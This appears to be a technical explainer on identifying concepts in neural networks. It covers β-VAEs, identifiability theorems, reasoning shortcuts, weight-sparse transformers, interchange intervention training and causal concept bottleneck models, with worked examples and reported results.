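The first term is the reconstruction error. It is low when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second term measures how far the encoder's output $q(z \mid x)$ is from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, in which every unit is an independent standard normal. For one unit, the earlier formula for two normal distributions reduces to

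$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

A unit that carries no information about the image, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, adds nothing to the loss, while a unit with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats multiplied by β. Raising β therefore increases the penalty for encoding information about the image. With β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE.

When the encoder and decoder are both linear, the effect of β can be calculated exactly. Suppose images vary in a bird's position, with variance 4, and its size, with variance 0.5. The two factors are independent and change the pixels along perpendicular directions, and the decoder's noise variance is set to 0.1. The squared error left in each factor is then 0.1β, up to a maximum of the factor's variance, at which point the unit carries no information about it. The last column shows how much higher the loss is if each unit encodes an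 equal mixture of the two factors instead of one factor.

| β | Error in position | Error in size | Extra loss from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 (size is lost) | – |

Mixing position and size in the same units raises the loss because the noise in each unit is independent. Position varies more than size, so the best code represents it more precisely, and two equally mixed units cannot encode one factor more precisely than the other. Raising β from 1 to 4 quadruples the loss that mixing adds, but it also quadruples the reconstruction error. At β = 10, the model no longer encodes size.

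The calculation also shows that the separation depends on position and size having different variances. If their variances were equal, mixing the two factors would add nothing to the loss at any β.

### Why data alone cannot choose the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that without assumptions about both the model and the data, no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled examples.

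Suppose two independent factors, size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, each follow a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The joint density of the original factors is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation leaves that distance unchanged, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard normals. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images from $u$, equally often, as the original decoder does from $z$. Any collection of images, however large, therefore fits two descriptions equally well, one in which the factors are size and brightness and another in which they are "large and bright" and "large but dark".

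The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. There are always infinitely many one-to-one transformations $f$ that preserve the distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

The same argument works for factors that aren't normally distributed. If the factors are uniform, for example, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate them together, and convert them back. Rotating a hidden layer, as described earlier, left the task loss unchanged. Similarly, a model that describes the images perfectly can still mix the factors.

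Independent component analysis can recover independent sources from a linear mixture if the sources are not normally distributed. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that recovery generally fails when the mixing can be nonlinear, as it is when a scene becomes a photograph.

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, so a β-VAE might still work on real images because of their structure. In the linear example, the units lined up with the factors because the factors had different variances and changed the pixels in perpendicular directions. Both conditions depend on the images, and human concepts are not guaranteed to meet them.

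### The experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested the methods by training more than 12,000 models. They used the β-VAE and five related methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven datasets. The images showed simple shapes, toy figures, cars and small 3D scenes, and the true factors were known for every image. They scored each model on six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, compares the two units that share the most information with a factor and measures how much more the first shares than the second. The gap is large when a single unit holds the factor.

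On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and the other quantities available without labels did not consistently track disentanglement. Settings that worked on one dataset also transferred poorly to others. A setting chosen by its score on one dataset did at least as well as a random setting 80.7% of the time on the same dataset with a new seed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the disentanglement measure changed too.

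Stronger penalties generally made the units' noisy values less correlated, as the formulas require. But people normally use the noise-free means as the representation, and for most methods those became more correlated. A longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help later classifiers learn from fewer examples either. Locatello and colleagues advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled. The datasets were also easier than real ones because their factors were designed to vary independently. Like concept whitening, methods that favour independent units are poorly suited to concepts that tend to occur together, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing.

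### What makes the factors identifiable

Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine them, up to harmless changes such as reordering. A single collection of images is not enough to identify the original factors, because the rotated factors fit it equally well. Three kinds of additional information can make the factors identifiable.

**Paired examples.** Suppose two images differ only in the bird's size, which rises from 1 to 2 while brightness stays at 1. One number changes in the original description, but both change in the rotated one, from (1.41, 0) to (2.12, 0.71). A penalty on the number of units that differ within a pair therefore favours the original axes. Neighbouring video frames can serve as pairs because little changes between them. But pairs cannot separate two factors that always change together.

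An **auxiliary variable** is something recorded with each image, such as the time, camera or site. Suppose size and brightness both have variance 1 at one site, while at another size has variance 4 and brightness still has variance 1. At the second site, the covariance of the rotated factors is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Only the original axes give independent factors at both sites. If both variances had risen to 4, the second site would not have helped identify the original axes.

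**Interventions.** An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone, which helps distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones. Suppose someone photographs only birds of average size, so that $z_1 = 0$. The original factor $z_1$ is now constant, while both rotated factors still vary and $u_2$ always equals $-u_1$.

All three recover the factors but not their names. Someone still has to find out that unit 4 represents size, and whether its value rises or falls as the bird gets larger.

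### From independent factors to causes

Many concepts are related because one causes another. Rain makes people open umbrellas, so a network trained on street photographs should not have to treat rain and umbrellas as independent. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes a research programme that allows for such relations and aims to discover high-level causal variables, such as rain, from low-level observations, such as pixels. Discovering these variables is harder than training a network to follow a causal model that someone has already written down.

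A causal model specifies how each variable arises from its causes:

$$S_i = h_i(\text{causes of } S_i,\ \text{noise}_i)$$

If $S_1$ is rain and $S_2$ is umbrellas, $h_2$ takes rain as an input, but $h_1$ does not take umbrellas. A purely statistical model captures only that the two occur together. It can be used to predict rain from open umbrellas, but not to work out that closing them will not stop the rain. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that causal knowledge should therefore remain useful when conditions change, whereas statistical predictions are reliable only while they stay the same.

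Suitable data is hard to get. Schölkopf and colleagues note that learning causal relations frequently requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene. Some methods also assume causal sufficiency, which means that the variables include every cause that any of them share. An archive of knee x-rays from one hospital contains no interventions and leaves out common causes such as a patient's old injuries.

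Even with ideal data, the learned factors might not match human concepts. Schölkopf and colleagues say the right level of detail for causal variables depends on the tasks and the available interventions. A causal model of a street scene could have one variable for "rain" or separate ones for the size and speed of the drops, and either model could be correct.

### Recovering a few concepts

Recovering every cause behind an image can take a very large number of datasets. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that recovering only a few chosen concepts takes far fewer datasets. They assume that each image has a hidden code $z$, which may contain thousands of numbers, and define a simple concept as a direction $a$ in the space of codes. The concept's value for an image is $t = a^{T}z$. For "red", $t$ might be the intensity of the colour.

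The data consist of an ordinary collection of images and several filtered ones. A collection filtered for red at level $b$ contains mostly images whose redness is close to $b$. With normally distributed filtering errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the filtered and ordinary collections differ by

$$\ln\frac{p_b(z)}{p(z)} = -\frac{(b-t)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const} = -\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{b\,t}{\sigma^2} + \text{const}$$

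A network can learn this quantity by learning to predict which collection an image came from. Suppose σ = 1 and there are two filtered collections, at $b = 1$ and $b = 3$. Subtracting one log-ratio from the other cancels the $t^2$ terms and leaves $2t$ plus a constant. This gives every image's redness, up to a scale factor and a shift, although nobody scored any image for redness.

In general, $n$ concepts typically take $n + 2$ collections, of which one is the ordinary collection. For five concepts in a code of 1,000 numbers, that is seven collections, compared with about 1,000 for recovering the whole code. Rajendran and colleagues also considered adapting the proof behind the iVAE, a method based on auxiliary variables, which would require $2n + 1$. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

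- Different codes give different images, and the image changes smoothly with the code.
- The concepts are straight directions in the code, and none is a combination of the others.
- The filtering errors are normally distributed with the same variance throughout.
- The collections combine concepts and levels in sufficiently varied ways. For every two concepts, at least one collection filters for the first without filtering for the second.

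Training does not require specifying which concepts each collection was filtered for. But someone has to assemble the collections, and gathering pictures of dark red objects already means applying the concept "red". The method therefore still needs supervision, though a weaker form than a label on every image.

In synthetic tests with two to four concepts and codes of three to eight numbers, the average correlation between recovered and true concept values was between 0.86 and 0.98. Rajendran and colleagues also shifted a language model's activations along a "truthfulness" direction, which raised its accuracy on a set of misleading questions from 25.7% to 29.5%. This second experiment does not test the theorem, because they assumed that the model had already learned truthfulness as a direction.

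*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) first learns variables by causal representation learning, then uses a few labelled examples to match the variables to concepts. For the linear version of its method, it proves how accurate the matching will be with a limited number of labels. A neural network did the same matching slightly better but took 100 times as much computing time.

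### Correct answers from the wrong concepts

Another possible substitute for concept labels is a fixed logical rule that computes the answer from the concepts. Neuro-symbolic models combine such a rule with a network that predicts the concepts. Training normally uses labels only for the answers, in the hope that the rule will force the concepts to take their intended meanings.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) explains why learning concepts without concept labels often fails. Its example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if the light is red or there is a pedestrian". A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop at exactly the right times, so its training loss is as low as possible even though its concepts are wrong. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

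The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. An ambulance allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency will drive on when the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light.

Marconato and colleagues also give a formula for the number of shortcuts. Let $g$ be a combination of true concepts, $\beta(g)$ the answer that the rule gives for it, and $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the network reports. Under idealised conditions, the number of networks with perfect answers is the number of functions α that satisfy

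$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

With only "red light" and "pedestrian", there are four combinations. Three of them mean "stop", and the network can report any of those three for each without changing the answer. The combination that means "go" has only one possible report. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. Additional constraints on training reduce the number:

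| Training | Solutions | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The car's rule alone | 27 | 26 |
| The network must also be able to rebuild the scene from its concepts | 6 | 5 |
| The network must also give correct answers for the ambulance | 4 | 3 |
| Rebuilding and the ambulance together | 2 | 1 |
| The car's rule and labels for red lights only | 4 | 3 |
| The car's rule and labels for both concepts | 1 | 0 |

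More data would not help, because these counts already assume that the training data include every combination. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) makes the same point about the driving example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The car's rule is symmetric because swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" leaves it unchanged, much as rotating two normal factors leaves their distribution unchanged.

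*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) studies a task in which a network must decide whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. Each answer fits four of the eight bit combinations, so the network can map the eight inputs to combinations in $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ ways and still get every answer right. Requiring the network to rebuild its input reduces this to $4! \times 4! = 576$, because each input then needs its own combination. Networks trained on this task found shortcuts both with and without that requirement.

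The counts show that a network can give perfect answers without learning the correct concepts, even when the rule is right and the data are complete. They do not give the probability of a shortcut, because training does not select among these solutions at random. Marconato and colleagues conclude that no remedy is widely effective and that remedies that don't use concept labels are limited.

### Holding most weights at zero

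Besides limiting the information that units carry, as the β-VAE does, training can limit the connections between them by making the weights sparse. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many units.

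Weight sparsity also removes the freedom to rotate a layer's channels. Suppose two units each read from one channel, which takes two nonzero weights in total. After a 45-degree rotation of the channels, each unit must read from both, which takes four. Most rotations would exceed a fixed limit on nonzero weights, so some axes work better than others.

After each step of ordinary gradient-based training, the program keeps the largest entries in every weight matrix, the same fraction in each, and sets the rest to zero. All weights can be nonzero at the start, and this fraction falls gradually during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also let only about a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero.

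To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do it:

1. A mask marks each node as kept or deleted. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the network's main data stream.
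2. Deleted nodes stay fixed at their average activation over the training data.
3. Training adjusts the mask to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes, with a target loss of 0.15. That corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
4. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes, averaged over the tasks with a geometric mean.

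Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Deleting the circuit's nodes from the full network made it much worse at the task.

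When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to interpret but makes the model worse at predicting the next token. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best models. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps between the two, and could steer the dense model by changing the sparse one. They describe these results as preliminary.

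### What follow-up work found in 2026

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

The circuits did not always show how the full network worked. In one test, the model had to continue openings like "when rita went to the woods," with "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The network had no reason to have learned this nonsense task, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, predicting "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

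In another task, the model had to supply the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can choose the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one that does not match the second name's. Both rules work if the two names always differ in gender, as they did in the examples used for the search. When both names had the same gender, the full network was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have relied on the second rule alone. Yet the search often returned a circuit that used only that rule.

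Drori blames the circuit search, not sparse training itself. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Even so, the nonsense task shows that a small and accurate circuit can be largely a product of the search.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one nonzero weight at a time, rather than searching for circuits, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the change, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

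On ten new samples of text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights tested in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's. Only 1.5% passed in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no short description that held up.

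Sparsity may have to be present during training to have this effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained image models, and the circuits then took up a larger share of the nodes. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats the level of sparsity as one factor that can change a conclusion about circuits. Its models have about 416 million weights and range from fully dense to 90% zeros. Even the sparsest of them is far denser than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

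### Why small circuits need not match human concepts

Circuit size counts connections and doesn't measure whether a node stands for something a person would recognise. Gao and colleagues call it only a proxy for interpretability. In their more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

One of their clearest circuits shows how a node can differ from the concept its name suggests. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages these detections over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This average, which could naturally be called "nesting depth", also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a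 single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Similarly capable dense models failed in the same way.

The smallest circuit can also leave out concepts that people consider essential. A network that stops a car for red lights and pedestrians could have one unit for each concept and a third that combines them, or a single unit that responds to anything the car should stop for. The single unit needs fewer connections and produces the same output, so a preference for small circuits favours it, even though its response does not distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

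## Training a network to follow a causal model

When researchers favor small circuits, training still determines the intermediate steps of a computation. Researchers can instead write the steps down as a causal model and train the network to follow them. A concept is causal in the model if changing its value changes the output, and causal in the world if changing the property itself would change the outcome.

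In Koh and colleagues' arthritis example, swelling is causal in the model but not in the world. The reverse can happen too:

| Concept | Causal in the model | Causal in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling, in a bottleneck that computes the arthritis grade from it | yes | no |
| Smoking, in a network with separate outputs for smoking and lung cancer | no | yes |
| Smoking, in a model that computes the risk of lung cancer from it | yes | yes |

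### Training on swapped values

Interchange intervention training makes a chosen variable causal in the model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Suppose a network has to add three numbers, and we want it to compute (a + b) + c with the inner sum as a separate step:

1. Write the causal model. It has one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and its output is S + c.
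2. Assign S to particular hidden units, such as the first ten units of the second layer.
3. Pick a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, S is 9 for the source. Putting this value into the base computation gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Make the same swap in the network. Run it on the source, copy the activations of the ten units, and paste them in while running the network on the base.
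5. Train the network to output 12 after the swap.

Without the swap, the right answers are 6 for the base and 15 for the source. The label 12 is not the right answer for either input, so the network can produce it only by combining information from both. The ten units never receive the label 9, so they can encode the sum in any form the later layers can use.

One swap is weak evidence that the ten units hold a + b, because the result would also be 12 if they held b + c (1 + 11). With the source (4, 5, 10), the result is 12 if they hold a + b and 16 if they hold b + c, so training needs many different pairs of inputs.

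Let $\text{Int}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of a model $M$ on base $b$ when the variable $V$ has the value it takes on source $s$. For a causal model $C$, a network $N$ and the units $\Pi(V)$ assigned to $V$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{swap}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \ell\Big(\text{Int}(C, b, s, V),\; \text{Int}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

where $\ell$ is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. If base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing and the term is the usual task loss. Gradients flow back through both runs, so the weights below the swapped units receive two updates. Researchers can add this loss to the task loss or to a concept loss.

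Geiger and colleagues give a small example of a network that has the right outputs but the wrong structure. It computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs that are 0 (false) or 1 (true), using two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1$, which is correct for all four inputs. The causal model assigns $x_1$ to the first unit and $x_2$ to the second. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 0), and the first unit's value in the base is replaced with its value from the source. The causal model now has two true values, so it outputs "true". The network's sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Over all pairs of inputs and both units, the network's output matches the causal model's on 26 of 32 swaps. This share, 81.25%, is the interchange intervention accuracy. A single training step on one failed swap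 raised it to 100% without changing the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

### Effects on accuracy and generalisation

In Geiger and colleagues' first experiment, each image is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. If it is 0–3, the answer is the top-right digit; if 4–6, the bottom-left; and if 7–9, the bottom-right. The training images never have a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and certain digits are similarly missing from each of the bottom positions. The test images have the missing digits in those positions. The causal model has one variable for each digit, and each variable is assigned to the matching quarter of an early layer in an 18-layer image network.

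| Training | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task (extra loss for each digit) | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange and multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange, no swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Every version was over 99% accurate on the training images, so the extra loss did not noticeably reduce accuracy on them. Multi-task training made each digit decodable but, at least by this measure, did not change how the network used the digits.

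The last row helps explain the gain. In the main version, a swap can copy the values of the hidden units for a "2" at the bottom left into the units for the top right, even though no training image has a "2" there. Without such swaps, the network failed the test almost completely. Data augmentation, which pastes a quarter of one image into another and computes the new answer from the causal model, also closed most of the gap. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training the network to treat a digit the same way in every position. Swapping hidden units instead of pixels added three points.

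In the second experiment, a network read a command describing a target in a grid world by size, colour and shape, and had to produce the actions for reaching it. On new combinations involving size, the network got 41.7% of action sequences exactly right after standard training, 65.7% after interchange training, and 74.8% after interchange training with a multi-task loss. For new directions of travel, the figures were 0%, 0.3% and 14.7%, so training the network to follow the right causal model did not guarantee generalisation.

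The third experiment used only text. BERT, a pre-trained language model, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The intermediate variable was the relation between two phrases inside the sentences. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" implies "eats some bread". An earlier BERT model had reached about 90% accuracy on this dataset. Interchange training on layer 6 or later brought both accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. Data augmentation also gave near-perfect accuracy but very low interchange accuracy, which makes this the clearest of the three experiments in showing that a network can answer correctly without the causal model's internal structure.

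All three tasks are synthetic, and their rules are known completely. Few real tasks come with a complete causal model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to predicting blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. The software library *pyvene* (2024) includes a demonstration setup for interchange training on a layer of the language model GPT-2, but this is not evidence about accuracy.

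### What causal abstraction guarantees

If the swap loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that matching interventions on the two have matching effects:

$$\text{Int}(C, b, s, V) = \kappa\Big(\text{Int}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big) \quad \text{for all } b, s$$

Here κ converts the network's output into an answer, for example by picking the class with the highest score. Perfect interchange accuracy doesn't imply zero loss. The "and" network reached 100% interchange accuracy while its loss was still above zero, because its answers were right but not fully confident.

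Causal abstraction limits the harm from leakage. Suppose the ten units for a + b also carried c, and the later layers used it. A swap would then bring in the source's c, and the output could be 15 instead of the correct 12. Under causal abstraction, the units may still contain extra information, but it cannot change the answer in any of the swaps, whereas a concept loss does not rule that out.

The guarantee covers only the variables and swaps that someone has specified. Geiger and colleagues treat one variable at a time, and researchers usually check a random sample of input pairs because there are too many to check them all. The guarantee also does not cover how the network recognises a concept, so a network that infers a blue jay's crown colour from the rest of the bird can still pass every swap test on ordinary photographs. Finally, the guarantee does not show that the causal model is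 true, since the same procedure would train a network to follow a false one.

### The objection that any network matches any algorithm

Researchers also use causal abstraction to analyse networks that are already trained. They then have to search for the variable, which may be spread over many units. The usual search applies an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations. It swaps some of the resulting coordinates and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$.

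Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
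- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

A flexible map φ can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Since each input leaves a distinct pattern of activations, φ can identify the input and write a + b into the chosen coordinates. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ starts from a sum of 9 and c = 3, and only has to return some activations for which the network outputs 12. The swap can therefore produce the right output even if the network never computed a + b.

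The experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. The models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right name. Sutter and colleagues used a neural network as the map and matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. On a smaller task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, untrained networks exceeded 80% interchange accuracy. One algorithm for that task, which copies the first input, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it.

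Two results suggest how to tell a real match from an artificial one. The flexible map failed on test sentences with names that were absent from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not compute much, interchange accuracy roughly followed the language model's progress in learning the task.

Restricting φ to linear maps is reasonable only if networks store causal variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a pre-trained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Sutter and colleagues are less confident that the storage is linear, and they could not find a principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

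Interchange training largely avoids the problem because researchers fix the mapping before training. The ten units stand for a + b, and there is no φ to do the addition. Only the network's weights can change, so if the swaps succeed, the network must have learned to store the right information in those units and use it.

Even with a fixed mapping, the results can depend on which mapping was chosen, as the glucose paper notes. Geiger and colleagues found that assigning the digits to layers near the output did not work. Trying many mappings and reporting the best brings back some of the freedom that Sutter and colleagues warn about. Networks can also overfit. Without swaps between positions, the digit network's interchange accuracy was 99.5% on training images but 16.9% on test images, so only swaps on new inputs are good evidence.

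A swap can also create activations that no real input produces, as it did in the "and" network. In principle, a network could use the assigned units only when such activations occur and compute its ordinary answers another way. Both methods would give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so neither the loss nor more test data would reveal the difference.

### Causal graphs among concepts

An ordinary concept bottleneck also has a causal structure, but a simple one in which every concept points directly to the target and no concept affects another. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough". Someone who reads its structure as a description of the world might conclude that treating the cough would lower the risk of cancer.

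Two newer designs, both cited in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), let concepts depend on each other. In *Causal Concept Graph Models* (2024), Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues aim to let people follow the model's own reasoning, whether or not it matches the world. De Felice and colleagues also want the model's graph to match real causes. Both designs start with named concepts, so they don't address the separate problem of discovering causal variables from raw data.

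Dominici and colleagues' model predicts every concept twice. The encoder computes a set of numbers $u_i$ from the image for each concept $i$, and a first copy of the concept, $v_i'$, depends only on $u_i$. The final value $v_i$ depends on $u_i$ and on the first copies of the concepts that point to it:

$$p\big(v_i \mid u_i,\ \{v_j' : j \text{ points to } i\}\big)$$

The copies prevent loops, such as smoking depending on cancer while cancer depends on smoking. The target is another variable in the graph. Dominici and colleagues report that the model generalises as well as opaque models, and that correcting a wrong intermediate step improves both the later predictions and the explanation.

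De Felice and colleagues' model has a fixed graph. It predicts the concepts without causes directly from the image and computes every other concept as a weighted sum of its causes, or parents:

$$v_i = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{parents}(i)} \theta_{ij}(x)\, v_j$$

A second network computes new weights $\theta_{ij}$ for each input from the encoder's output. Training fits the encoder and this second network together, with a weight of 0.8 on the concept loss and 0.2 on the task loss. As in concept embedding models, training also replaces a quarter of the predicted concepts with their true values.

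An expert can supply the causal graph. Otherwise, an algorithm looks for statistical dependencies in the concept labels. These often don't determine which way an arrow points. For each undetermined arrow, a language model with access to relevant documents gives ten answers, and the majority decides the direction.

### Accuracy with a causal graph

De Felice and colleagues compared their model with several others. The targets below are whether a person's mouth is slightly open, an invented survival score for birds, a collapsed lung on a chest x-ray, and two variables from simulated medical data with most of the concepts removed.

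| Model | Faces | Birds | Chest x-rays | Breathlessness, one concept | Blood pressure, six concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 75.0% | 60.3% | 80.0% | 71.0% | 62.8% |
| Bottleneck, linear head | 71.1% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 56.0% | 52.7% |
| Concept embeddings | 74.7% | 56.2% | 80.1% | 69.7% | 61.8% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 72.2% | 59.9% | 78.4% | 61.8% | 53.5% |
| Causal graph | 74.7% | 58.1% | 80.5% | 70.8% | 60.5% |

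The causal model is nearly as accurate as the opaque network, but its accuracy doesn't seem to come only from the concepts. In the fourth column, where the only concept left is whether the patient smokes, the causal model reaches 70.8% accuracy, compared with 56.0% for an ordinary bottleneck. The extra information must come through the weights, which depend on the whole input.

De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function, whatever graph the model uses, because the second network can adjust the weights to the parents' values. If the best output is 6, for example, the network can set the weight to 3 when a parent's value is 2 and to 1.5 when it is 4. The parent's value then hardly matters, and the weights are in effect a side channel.

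The weights can also misrepresent causal effects. In an example from De Felice and colleagues, the model predicts that a patient has lung cancer but no breathlessness, because the weight from "tuberculosis or lung cancer" to breathlessness is negative and outweighs the positive weight from bronchitis. Lung disease normally makes breathlessness more likely, so the arrow is right but its effect has the wrong sign. De Felice and colleagues say they do not claim to recover the true equations.

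### Interventions that spread

When someone overwrites a concept in a model that follows a causal graph, the model also recomputes everything downstream, whereas an ordinary bottleneck leaves the other concepts unchanged. For example, if someone corrects "smoker", the causal model recomputes bronchitis and then breathlessness. De Felice and colleagues found that their model's predictions of downstream variables improved more than those of other models, and with fewer corrections. Part of this advantage comes from the measure, which includes concepts that an ordinary bottleneck cannot update.

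A graph can also block a misleading shortcut. In one test, all odd digits were green in the training images, but the even digits were green in the test images. Every model learned the shortcut and failed. But the language model had removed the arrow from colour to "odd or even" in the graph, so correcting the digit raised the causal model's accuracy to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model.

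However, the causal rule is not always right for corrections. An intervention on a causal model cuts the arrows into the changed variable, because a forced value is not evidence about the variable's usual causes. But a doctor who corrects "breathless" to "yes" is reporting a fact about the patient, which makes bronchitis, a possible cause, more likely. A model that updates only downstream concepts does not use this evidence. A stochastic bottleneck can use it, because its concepts are correlated in both directions, but it may also pass on correlations that hold only in the training data.

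### When the graph is wrong

Dominici and colleagues describe a model that predicts heart attacks with the chain "lung cancer → smoking → heart attack". The first arrow is backwards, but the predictions can still be good because people with lung cancer are more likely to smoke. The model meets their standard of transparency because a person can follow every step. But it would give bad advice, because setting "smoking" to "no" doesn't change the predicted risk of lung cancer.

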